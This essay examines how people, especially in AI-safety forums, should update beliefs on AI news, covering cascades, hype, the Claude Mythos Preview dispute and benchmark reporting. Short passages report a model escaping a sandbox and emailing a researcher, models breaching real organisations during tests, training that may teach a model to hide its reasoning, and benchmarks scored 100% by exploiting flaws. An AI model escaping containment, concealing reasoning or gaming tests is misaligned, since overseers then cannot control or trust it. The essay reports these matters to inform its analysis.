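However, people who care about a question probably both read more and think harder, so the correlation doesn't show that reading more would help everyone. An experiment within the tournament gives better evidence about making small changes to forecasts. The organisers randomly chose about half the participants for an hour of training on base rates, combining sources and responding to new information. The researchers reported in Scientific American that the trained group changed their forecasts more often and by smaller amounts, and that their accuracy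 improved by roughly 8–10%. The organisers hadn't designed the training to affect how often or how far people changed their forecasts. The lesson on base rates resembles Alexander's advice to know how often something happens before reacting to the latest case.

Superforecasters, the top 2% of each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question once they had earned the title, with a typical change of 11 points. People in the main group made 2.0 forecasts per question, with a typical change of 20 points. Chan had told Kwa that superforecasters tend to move by one or two points every week, but their changes in the tournament were larger and less frequent on average. Questions lasted 110 days on average, so superforecasters made about one change a month. They may have read about their questions every day, but they didn't change their forecasts on most days.

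Atanasov and colleagues also tested whether the forecasters would have done better with larger or smaller changes, by recalculating everyone's final forecasts with each change 10%, 20% or 30% larger or smaller. Changes 20–30% larger would have improved the scores by only 0.3%, so on average the forecasters changed their forecasts by almost exactly the right amount.

This result and Augenblick and Rabin's finding of 20% too much movement, in forecasts that apparently came from the same tournament, may both be right, because a belief can move back and forth too much and still not get far enough from a bad starting point. Suppose someone begins at 30% on an event that later happens, and goes to 50%, back to 35% and then to 60%. Dropping to 35% and recovering adds a lot of movement, yet larger steps in the same directions would have left the final forecast closer to the truth. The groups also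 differed, since Augenblick and Rabin included many people who rarely took part.

The tournament's lessons may apply less to p(doom). The tournament's questions had clear answers within months, so forecasters could find out that they were overreacting and correct the habit, but someone estimating p(doom) may never get that feedback.

### Whether to be alarmed in advance

In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked for Open Philanthropy, criticised a pattern he had noticed in himself and others of becoming much more worried about AI after trying a new model. Citing conservation of expected evidence, he argued that people who already expect AI to improve, and expect to be alarmed when it does, should be alarmed now.

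In his example, you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly clever. You will put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your p(doom) today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. It will probably rise, but only by eight points, and there is a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points.

Carlsmith thinks people often go wrong because a distant danger doesn't feel real. Long before a frighteningly clever GPT-6 exists, you might guess that seeing it would lead you to put the danger at only 20%, so you put it at 18% today. If you find yourself at 50% when the model arrives, very little of the change comes from the news, because you already expected the model. Most of it comes from having misjudged how you would respond.

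He made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that AI capable of causing one would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% if such AI existed. He realised that he would be much more frightened than an 8% chance warranted, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

The argument also limits how far anyone should expect their worry to grow. The chance that a probability ever grows to x times its current size should be at most one in x. If someone at 1% had more than a one-in-ten chance of reaching 10%, their average future probability would exceed 1% even if it fell to zero in every other case. A sceptic who says 1% but admits that an impressive model would probably take them to 10% has therefore given the wrong number.

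Similar arithmetic limits how often readers should expect to swing between two levels of belief. If they weigh evidence well, a belief at 20% has at most a two in three chance of ever rising to 30%, and then at most a seven in eight chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of making that round trip ten times is therefore below half a percent. A reader who expects to swing between those figures with each week's headlines isn't weighing evidence well.

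But someone who expects to be alarmed might be predicting an overreaction. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who is afraid of flying and knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on board. They shouldn't adopt that estimate before leaving home. He mostly trusts his later self about AI, though, because he will have seen more of it by then.

Readers of daily news can check whether their reactions last. If a release raises their p(doom) by ten points and the number drifts back within a month, although nothing reassuring has happened, the rise probably came from their mood, and they should learn to discount such alarm. If the rise lasts, and the same thing happens after several releases they had expected, Carlsmith's advice applies and they should raise their estimate before the next expected release.

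*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* answers a cruder version of the argument, in which anyone whose worry keeps rising should notice the trend and move immediately to where it is heading. The essay points out that worry can rationally rise for years. Suppose that either someone finds a way to make AI safe or a catastrophe follows. Each year without a solution should then raise worry slightly, while finding a solution would lower it a lot.

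For example, take someone who starts at 40% and gives a solution a 10% chance of arriving each year. A solution would take them to zero, and a year without one would take them to about 44%. Weighted by their chances, these two outcomes still average 40%. After three years without a solution, they will have risen each year and reached 55%. Going straight to 100% would be a mistake, because a solution may still come.

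This is consistent with Carlsmith's more careful argument, which is about the average change in a belief. He borrows a similar case from Katja Grace, about someone in a boat who gets slightly more worried as a hoped-for "no waterfall" sign fails to appear. Steady movement in one direction becomes suspicious when no possible good news could balance it. Carlsmith also accepts that making the full change at once is sometimes right. If someone is calm only because of a particular obstacle to dangerous AI, and a new model overcomes it, they should stop being calm immediately instead of looking for another obstacle.

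### What a change in timelines can show

Overreaction to news seems likely to show up in timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* described moving their middle estimate from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035. They had at first trusted other people's forecasts, including those on the forecasting site Metaculus. The language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 then removed much of their doubt that progress would continue, and a later model, Minerva, showed them that getting such systems to do mathematics was easier than they had thought.

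The dates alone can't show whether a change as large as 15 to 20 years was too much. The limit on movement depends on probabilities staying between 0% and 100%, and dates have no such bounds. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be normal for a rational person facing the right kind of uncertainty. To test a timeline for overreaction, a researcher also needs to know how wide the forecaster's range was at each step and how much it narrowed.

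Someone's predicted date for human-level AI can keep slipping even if they haven't changed their mind. Suppose they always give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, if it hasn't arrived already. Their median estimate will always be between six and seven years away, so each year without it pushes the date back by a year. Their probability of its arrival by a fixed deadline is a more sensible measure. For a deadline ten years away, that probability falls from 65% to 61% after the first year without human-level AI.

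Two groups can also revise their forecasts in opposite directions on the same evidence without either overreacting. Suppose one group expected the length of the tasks AI can complete to double every four months, another expected it to double every year, and a good measurement comes out at seven months. The first group should lengthen its timeline and the second should shorten its timeline. A move further apart would be harder to explain, though it could happen if the groups disagreed about what the measurement meant.

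One reversal is weak evidence that a forecaster is irrational, though it may look suspicious. Suppose a team gives a 40% chance to human-level AI by 2030, cuts this to 25% after a disappointing year and returns to 40% after an impressive one. The squares of the two changes add up to 0.045, while the average total for a rational forecaster who starts at 40% is 0.24. The team could make the same round trip five times without exceeding that average.

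## Hype, repetition and shared beliefs

A group can form a badly mistaken belief even if each member handles evidence reasonably well. Members learn much of what they know from each other, and they often can't tell whether ten people who agree have separate reasons or are all relying on the same one.

Hype makes this worse. Hype means claims about AI that go beyond their evidence and spread because they excite people, alarm them or help sell something. These claims often exaggerate a real result, so a reader who rejects the whole story can also be wrong.

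### Counting one report several times

Take the reader who gave a flagship model a 20% chance of release before the end of the year. A newspaper report with a likelihood ratio of 3 justified raising that to 43%. Now suppose the reader misses the newspaper but sees three people repeat its report on X, and treats each post as separate evidence. The odds become:

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4

That gives a probability of 87%. The arithmetic is correct, but the second and third posts would have appeared whether or not a release was coming, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 43%.

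Some repetition adds evidence. Suppose the second post comes from someone with contacts at the company, who would repeat such a report in 90% of cases where a release was coming and 60% where it wasn't. The post is then 1.5 times as likely if a release is coming, which raises the probability of a release from 43% to 53%. Three newspapers with separate sources could justify 87%. The reader therefore needs to know where each person got the story, which posts on X rarely make clear.

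### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, people adopt a belief because others hold it, so its popularity stops being evidence. The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In this model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new crop, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue about which it is, and every clue has the same chance of being right, say 75%. Everyone can see what earlier people chose, but not their clues.

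The first person follows their own clue. The second person can work out that clue from the first person's choice, and makes the same choice if their own clue agrees. If the clues disagree, they cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two people both adopt the crop. That happens 66% of the time if the crop is good and 16% of the time if it is bad, so before considering their own clue, the third person has odds of 4.2 to 1 that it is good. An unfavourable clue divides those odds by 3, leaving 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance that the crop is good. The third person should therefore adopt the crop even if their own clue is unfavourable.

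The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from the third person's choice. They are in the same position as the third person and also adopt the crop, as does everyone after them. A thousand people may grow the crop because of two clues, or one clue and a coin toss.

The cascade settles on the wrong choice 19% of the time, even though nobody in this story has reasoned badly. If the first 11 people had shown each other their clues, the majority would have been right 97% of the time. Cascades also start quickly. Even when the clues are hardly better than coin tosses, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is below 0.1%.

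A cascade is easy to break because it depends on so few clues. One piece of public evidence can be enough to make people consult their own clues again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if the public sees an average of one extra clue per 1,000 people, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person rises from 81% to 86%. With an average of ten, it rises to 98%. This is a good argument for letting outside news into a community.

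In the model, a very unreliable announcement before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it makes the first choices less informative to people who choose later. The paper's example is the sketchy early reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol, which set off a fad. First-day impressions of a new AI model may have a similar effect.

Forum members have an advantage over the people in the model because they can explain their reasons. When everyone can see the earlier clues as well as the choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence will change people's minds. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), found that learning from others can lead people to pool information efficiently or to stop pooling it completely. A post that announces "my timelines have shortened" resembles a choice in the model, while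 one that describes twenty tasks the writer gave a new system, and how many it completed, resembles a clue.

On X, people can see what others share much more easily than the evidence behind it. The LessWrong member lc, who thinks nobody can use X for news about politics or current events without going "a little crazy", blames what people share more than what they write. lc, who sells security software, noticed Yudkowsky sharing a post about the CrowdStrike computer outage. The post described audit requirements that lc says don't exist, but it would have seemed plausible to someone outside the industry. Another member described storms of nonsense in AI news, in which a few people thoughtlessly share a claim from a random account and others then assume there must be something to it.

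One commenter guessed that there is a 70–90% chance that someone they respect will be angrier and less thoughtful on X than elsewhere. That is an impression, and people tend to remember the worst posts. Another commenter recalled that a critic of Yudkowsky's posts couldn't find a bad recent example when asked for one. But even if X doesn't change anyone's character, its sharing button makes it very easy to share a conclusion without the evidence for it.

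### Who gains from a stronger claim

AI companies need billions of dollars from investors, so their leaders have good reason to describe every new model as a major advance. In 2024, members of the EA Forum discussed Sam Altman's promise that GPT-5 would be much better than GPT-4. One thought the promise should change nobody's mind, because every chief executive says this about every new product. Another replied that Altman hadn't oversold his earlier launches and would hurt his reputation if he oversold this one. If the second member was right, the promise was at least weak evidence that GPT-5 would be much better.

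Commentators want readers, and a headline like "New model is slightly better" attracts few, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Newspapers also select unusual stories (see the section on daily news). Writers can exaggerate further by leaving out the conditions of a test, which take up space and make the result sound weaker.

People who campaign for AI safety have a different motive, because alarming news supports what they have been saying for years. Even if they are sincere, they may check reassuring claims more carefully than frightening ones. One commenter on the EA Forum said that AI companies' marketing grew out of the community's own early ideas, which would make its members especially easy to fool.

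Sceptics have interests too. Some sell competing products, and others have publicly predicted that progress would stall. A motive doesn't show that a claim is false, but it does make the claim weaker evidence.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would share only with selected partners because it was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic's researchers called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Two days later Rob Wiblin, the host of the Caplan interview, recorded *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), a summary of about 300 pages of Anthropic's documents. He reported that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned a bug in the Firefox browser into an effective attack 1% of the time, and Mythos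 did so 72% of the time.

*Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the EA Forum, accused him of repeating a company's advertising with almost no analysis. It called the comparison selective and misleading because he left out the test conditions.

Those conditions are in the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks. The researchers used part of Firefox 147 without its sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can do after getting in. They gave each model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and five attempts at each group. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, both of which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had since fixed. The researchers then repeated the test without those bugs. *Firefox 147*, a page of notes on the system card, gives the figures from its charts:

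| Share of attempts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Full control, all bugs | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| At least partial control, all bugs | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Full control, two bugs removed | about 0% | 4.4% |
| At least partial control, two bugs removed | 7.6% | 85.2% |

So 72% was the share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of bugs that Mythos exploited. It used four different bugs in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6. A listener could easily have missed the difference, and the critic was right to complain. But the critic quoted only the fall to 4.4%, and left out that Opus 4.6 had scored about zero on the same test and that Mythos still gained partial control in 85% of attempts. Mythos was far better than its predecessor on both versions of the test.

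The critic also found the damaging 4.4% figure on page 51 of Anthropic's own document. Including the best evidence against its headline is unusually honest for an advertisement, although few people read that far.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reported the same result as a count of 181 working attacks produced by Mythos, which is 72.4% of 250 attempts. Anyone who saw the percentage in Wiblin's podcast and in *How scary is Claude Mythos?* on the EA Forum, and the count on a news site, might have thought that three sources agreed, when all three were repeating Anthropic's result.

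The critic wondered whether Mythos had learned about the two bugs from its training data. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested models in June on flaws that had become public only after their training data ended. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos turned new flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks in hours instead of weeks. These results, which also come from Anthropic, show that Mythos can write such attacks without having seen the bugs before, but they don't show what happened in the first test.

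### Evidence from outside Anthropic

*Against Credulous AI Hype* cited what it called an independent analysis, in which much smaller models had found many of the same flaws. The analysis came from AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding bugs. Commenters pointed out that AISLE gains if people believe that the software around a model matters more than the model. They also objected that AISLE had shown the models selected pieces of code and hadn't reported how often they raised false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because a model that called all code faulty would never miss a flaw.

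AISLE's case became stronger over the following weeks. It published a simple system that could repeat one of Mythos's discoveries without anyone pointing it to the right code. One commenter then compared AISLE's and Mythos's results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. AISLE had found five security flaws serious enough to receive a public reference number, and Mythos, searching afterwards, found one. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said he saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools. AISLE's founder later reported in the discussion that his company had searched again and found six more flaws that Mythos had missed. He had an interest in the comparison, but anyone can look up flaws with public numbers.

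Other results were better for Mythos. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that it had fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of the model, compared with 22 fixes from its earlier work with Opus 4.6. The two searches may not have involved the same effort, so these counts don't establish that Mythos is 12 times as good. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But no such researcher had found these 271 first, and a browser flaw is just as dangerous if a human could have found it.

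The internet company Cloudflare explained why people could disagree so much. When it ran other leading models with the same software, they found a fair number of the same bugs but usually stopped after describing them, while Mythos could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack. Mythos therefore seems only modestly better at finding bugs, at least compared with a well-designed rival system, but much better at exploiting them. The British government's AI Security Institute gave a fair summary, less dramatic than either side's, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

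The people arguing changed their minds a little. AISLE's main defender on the forum admitted he had overstated the case and accepted that Mythos was a big advance at writing attacks. The commenter who had argued most with him said that AISLE's earlier discoveries had shifted his view. Their views changed because they kept bringing new evidence to the discussion for weeks after most people had stopped reading it.

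### What else Wiblin claimed

Wiblin also inferred that Mythos could probably break out of "whatever software box we try to put it in", though he made clear that Anthropic hadn't said so. He cited an earlier version that had escaped from a sandbox after a simulated user told it to try, and had then emailed a researcher. However, according to the system card, outside testers gave Mythos a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox and it found no new way out, though they thought it might do better with a larger budget.

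Later events support his worry more than his wording. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported in July that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations because of badly configured tests. Anthropic has since said that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in such tests have increased its uncertainty. People do build faulty test environments, so a model that can escape only from those is still dangerous.

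Wiblin said that releasing Mythos would probably push Anthropic's annual revenue rate into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The critic thought this read like marketing for investors. A commenter replied that the rate had just gone from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, so another tripling would bring it close to $100 billion. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put it above $65 billion at the end of July. Had it kept tripling every three months, it would have been about $130 billion by then. The forecast was a simple extrapolation and has so far proved too optimistic, but revenue that doubles in four months gives little support to the view that the whole business is hype.

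The critic also suggested that Anthropic had held Mythos back to build excitement before selling shares to the public. Another commenter thought this was hard to reconcile with what the company had published. For instance, Anthropic admitted a mistake that outsiders would have struggled to discover. In about 8% of training episodes, the software that scored Mythos could see Mythos's private reasoning, which may have taught the model to hide its thoughts.

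Wiblin had spent much of his podcast on that admission and other reasons to distrust Anthropic's claim that Mythos was its best-behaved model yet. So he wasn't credulous in general, but he accepted alarming claims more easily than reassuring ones, which is the error one would expect from someone worried about AI.

### One model and several scores

Even an accurately reported score can mislead readers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave it two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

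The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize got the 62.7% score with a standard harness that doesn't favour any company, and it uses this score for comparisons with other models. It got the 99.9% score with a harness that has features OpenAI designed to manage what information the model keeps in view. A customer who will use those features may reasonably care more about the second score. A reader who sees 62.7% one day and 99.9% the next might think Astra improved by 37 points overnight.

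Even the lower score was far above the 0.5% or so that the best available model had scored when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March. Someone who dismissed Astra's result because OpenAI had chosen the more flattering number would have missed that improvement.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours under different assumptions. The lowest is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven weeks. If time horizons double every four months, those two estimates are about a year and a half of progress apart.

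METR said these figures weren't robust, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But a newspaper could accurately quote any of the three in a headline. People who expect rapid progress will easily remember 270 hours, while sceptics will prefer 11.3 hours.

Tests can also be flawed. *Against Credulous AI Hype* mentions an analysis that scored 100% on several major tests without solving a single task, by exploiting weaknesses in how the tests were run or scored. A commenter doubted that this affected many people on the forum, since few of them rely heavily on raw scores and METR openly discusses the limits of its own. But readers can still overrate a score after seeing it repeated in several places.

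### When a community listens mainly to itself

Avoiding outside news doesn't protect a community from cascades. If members ignore the press and X, they rely more on each other and on a few digest writers, such as Zvi, Jack Clark and Shakeel Hashim. Clark works at Anthropic, so readers have reason to want a second opinion on its models.

Suppose a digest writer is right about whether a story matters 85% of the time, and an ordinary reader 75% of the time. Each reader does better by trusting the writer, but if 11 readers do this, they are all wrong 15% of the time, whereas a majority of 11 independent readers would be wrong only 3% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues found a similar effect in a model where people choose in turn. If the first person is slightly better informed than everyone else, the second copies them, and nobody later learns anything more. If the first person is slightly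 worse informed, the second uses their own information, and everyone from the third person onwards is better off.

Readers could benefit from Zvi's knowledge and still form their own views by writing down what they think of a new model before reading his verdict. They could also follow two digests whose writers read the original documents, since two writers who rely on the same article will share its mistakes.

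A mood can also spread from person to person within a community. In early 2025, a post on the EA Forum argued that recent events should make people in AI safety rethink their plans. One of its arguments for short timelines was that nearly everyone the author knew of who had expected human-level AI to take longer had moved sharply towards predicting it in less than five years. The author admitted that there was "certainly potential for groupthink" but still thought the changes of mind were evidence.

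The friends' changes of mind were some evidence, because well-informed people sometimes know things that others don't. But if 20 friends had changed their minds after seeing OpenAI's o3 do well on a hard mathematics test, they were all responding to one piece of evidence, which the post had already counted separately. The post also cited forecasts by Altman and Amodei, who both run companies that benefit when investors expect human-level AI soon. Asking each friend what had changed their mind would have shown how many separate reasons they had.

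Groups of sceptics can do the same thing in reverse. In 2024 an EA Forum member wrote that the field was "drowning in unjustified hype" and that progress seemed to be slowing, and predicted that within a decade people would widely agree that progress had stalled. Several members disagreed, and one gave a reason to expect a steady stream of improvements. The decade isn't over, but less than two years later Mozilla was fixing 271 flaws that a language model had found. Experts have underestimated AI progress too, so a person who automatically discounts every impressive claim will often be wrong.

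Stenberg, the curl developer, judged claims about AI better than most. In the summer of 2025 he wrote a very negative post about AI-assisted security work. A few months later the company ZeroPath used AI to find bugs systematically in his software, and he changed his mind. When Mythos arrived, he welcomed the bug it found and said the excitement about the model was overdone. He could judge each claim separately because the reports were about code he knew well and he checked them himself.

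## What it costs a community to learn late

Someone who stops following the news avoids its exaggerations but keeps the picture of the world they had when they stopped. utilistrutil's case for reading more depends largely on the harm this does. People go on making plans based on beliefs that have gone out of date without anyone noticing. Officials and journalists who do keep up eventually notice that the group is behind, and stop treating it as expert. utilistrutil bets that people in AI safety collectively waste time and miss chances to establish their expertise because they are behind the news.

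If a fact changes n times a year and a reader hears about each change d years late, the reader is wrong about it for a fraction n × d of the time. The lead between the two equally good developers changes hands six times a year, so someone who hears two weeks late is wrong about who is ahead for 12 weeks in 52, or 23% of the time. If a policy changes once every four years, someone with the same delay is wrong about it roughly 1% of the time.

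Other facts change steadily. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of eight. But a person who knows about the doubling can estimate today's figure from last year's without reading any news. Learning late therefore does the most harm when events depart from the trend.

### The planned cuts at the AI Safety Institute

utilistrutil's main example of slow news is the plan to cut the US AI Safety Institute, which utilistrutil thinks took many days to reach many people in the community.

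The story broke on Wednesday 19 February 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) said that all probationary employees at NIST, the standards agency that contained the institute, expected to lose their jobs imminently, and that the cuts meant the institute "is gutted". Probationary employees are mostly people in their first year or two in a government job, which included nearly everyone at such a new institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* was more cautious, saying that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". By the next day, Meyer (2025) had written in Fortune's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute was "effectively done for".

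Matrice Jacobine posted the story on LessWrong that same day. It also appeared on the EA Forum, where the only comment was mostly about the cuts to semiconductor staff. Zvi covered the plan in *If we don’t build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win* before NIST had fired anyone, called it "a massive own goal" and begged his readers to do what they could. So the forums and their best-known digest carried the news promptly. utilistrutil may still be right that many members heard late, since hardly anyone discussed the LessWrong post, but that claim is one person's impression.

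On Monday 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the 497 that Axios's sources had expected. According to Axios (2025), 42 worked in the offices that fund chip factories, and none were technical staff. Three days later the Foundation for American Innovation published an essay, which also appeared as Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, saying the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition". The essay added that the White House had changed the memo behind the firings to say it wasn't ordering agencies to dismiss probationary staff.

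*Read More News* came out ten days after that essay and still used the plan to gut the institute as its example. When a commenter pointed out that the institute had survived, utilistrutil replied, "I would love to know what happened." Utilistrutil follows the news closely enough to recommend it to others, but had missed the outcome, which was available on the same news site as the original story. News of the outcome may well have spread more slowly, because fewer people share an article about staff keeping their jobs.

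The institute's later history is also hard to follow through headlines. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models and signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

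Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described CAISI as sidelined. The White House had removed its new director in April after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had changed its name again, had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

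Someone who learned in March 2025 that the institute had survived and then stopped following the story might now overestimate how much it can do. Checking on the institute every few months would soon correct that mistake.

### The slowdown in pretraining

utilistrutil's other example is the report that OpenAI was getting smaller gains from pretraining. It appeared in The Information by 9 November 2024, the date of TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024). Employees who had tested OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, said it was better than the company's existing models, but that the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It might not be reliably better at coding. OpenAI had set up a team to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short.

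Other outlets quickly added to the story. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* said that progress in language models "seems to have hit a ceiling". On 13 November 2024, Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* described new fears of a plateau. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* covered similar reports from employees at Google and Anthropic.

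utilistrutil says that this took a while to sink in. Some people didn't believe it until December, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that the era of easy gains from pretraining was over. That would be a delay of about a month. Part of it may have been reasonable doubt about anonymous sources, as utilistrutil accepts, though utilistrutil thinks that many people simply hadn't heard. On the other hand, the LessWrong researcher who disagreed with utilistrutil said that he and a colleague had noticed in May 2024 that OpenAI seemed to have run into a slowdown. He was six months ahead of the press, while other members were apparently a month behind it.

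The reports seem to have been right about pretraining, but a reader who concluded from them that AI progress was ending would have been badly wrong. Developers found large gains elsewhere, especially by training models to reason at length before they answer. By January 2025, OpenAI's o3, a model of this kind, had helped change the mood on the EA Forum. A member who lengthened their timelines in November might have had to shorten them again within two months. One who missed both stories and read a good summary in February would have avoided the reversal.

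However, someone whose research assumed that companies would keep making models bigger had a good reason to want the November report, whatever happened to AI overall.

### The forecasts about China

The delays in those two cases lasted days or weeks. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a LessWrong post, argues that prominent members of the community confidently underestimated Chinese AI for years, and haven't admitted it now that Chinese companies publish models close to the best American ones. It says that people who supported a pause because they thought only Western companies mattered should reconsider.

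DeepSeek, the best-known of those companies, released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and let anyone download both. The post lists several statements as failed predictions, and three of them show how much the cases differ.

| Statement | What happened later | Could the news have corrected it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company: there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries | Chinese companies came close to the frontier within about two years | Not easily when he said it |
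| The member Eva_B: China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing to build human-level AI | Chinese companies competed despite having fewer advanced chips | Partly, because China's wider AI ambitions were already public |
| The member garrison: a US commission's report had no evidence that China was racing to build human-level AI | Nothing that could change what was in the report | No |

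Leahy replied that he had been describing the situation at the time, when only American companies were driving the race. He compared himself to someone who says in 2006 that the economy isn't in recession and gets blamed when it is in 2008. That's a fair defense, but a listener deciding what to do about AI over the next decade might easily have taken "no appreciable risk" as a forecast.

garrison had a stronger defence. He had pointed out that a commissioner's claim about China's race had no support in the commission's own 793-page report, and had added that he wasn't claiming China was not racing. DeepSeek's later success doesn't put evidence into an earlier document. He conceded, though, that part of a comment by Gwern that he had shared had held up less well, and that DeepSeek had probably made China's government more interested in human-level AI.

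The accusation is strongest against the view that China had no interest in competing. The post's writer cited a 2018 South China Morning Post article saying that China wanted to be a global leader in AI by 2030 and already had an edge in academic papers, patents and funding. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written about the same ambition earlier. A member who didn't know about it needed a decent history of Chinese policy more than daily news.

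Wanting to lead in AI isn't the same as wanting to build AI that can do everything people can. When a commenter asked for evidence of the desire to build human-level AI, the writer replied that Chinese models were as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But a company could build such models to sell them, or to avoid falling behind, without believing in human-level AI.

The argument about "racing" made no progress because the two sides were discussing different claims. garrison suggested that a state would be racing if it did something dramatic, such as gathering most of its computing power into one national project. The writer thought this missed the point, since China had caught up whether or not it had such a project. Test scores can show whether China caught up, but finding out whether its government is racing would require looking at its spending and plans.

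Another commenter thought the main predictions had been sound. In his view, China still lacks computing power and its leaders still value stability, so it is unlikely to be the first to build dangerous AI. He thought everyone had expected it to follow closely behind. A commenter more sympathetic to the writer agreed that people had wrongly thought China was too far behind to matter, and that it had surprised them by publishing its models. But he said the writer's conclusion, that slowing down in the West is pointless because China won't, was a separate theory that DeepSeek hadn't proved.

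Daily news would have helped only a little with DeepSeek itself. One commenter remembered that almost nobody had heard of the company before V3, so anyone warning earlier could have said only that some Chinese laboratory would soon do something impressive. Someone who noticed V3 could have raised the alarm about four weeks before R1 made the company famous. The same commenter suspected that people who oppose a race are slow to mention facts that might speed it up, which would be a drawback of the discretion described earlier.

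The post's writer was also too quick to conclude that people hadn't changed their minds. Leahy wrote that he updates a lot and that the world had become worse in ways he had warned about. When Leahy didn't answer a further challenge, the writer declared that Leahy hadn't updated, and other members objected. The writer could have learned more by asking each person how likely they had thought it was, before DeepSeek, that a Chinese company would lead the field, and how likely they thought it was now.

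### Whether rationalists noticed Covid-19 early

Members who trust the community's judgement without much outside news often cite early 2020, when they say rationalists recognised the danger of Covid-19 before most people. If that is true, the community might not need the press, or might at least read it better than others do.

In *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, EA Forum member Yarrow Bouchard checked the dates and concluded that the story of LessWrong's early warning is a myth. Her main evidence is that the public, the press and governments were already worried when the first really alarmed posts appeared on LessWrong.

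| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Some shops in several North American cities sell out of face masks |
| 24–26 January | In a poll, 37% of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US |
| 2 February | The New York Times reports that many leading experts now expect a pandemic |
| 14–25 February | The S&P 500 falls by about 7.5% |
| 25 February | US health officials warn of severe disruption, and San Francisco declares an emergency |
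| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
| 28 February | LessWrong's most prominent early warning tells readers to prepare |
| 11 March | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic |

The LessWrong warning had appeared on a personal blog a day earlier, still two days after American officials issued theirs. It also included congratulations to the community on being ahead. Bouchard points out that LessWrong would have been at least three days faster if someone had prominently posted the official warning the day it came out. By her account, the community lost time by not passing on public news, which is utilistrutil's complaint.

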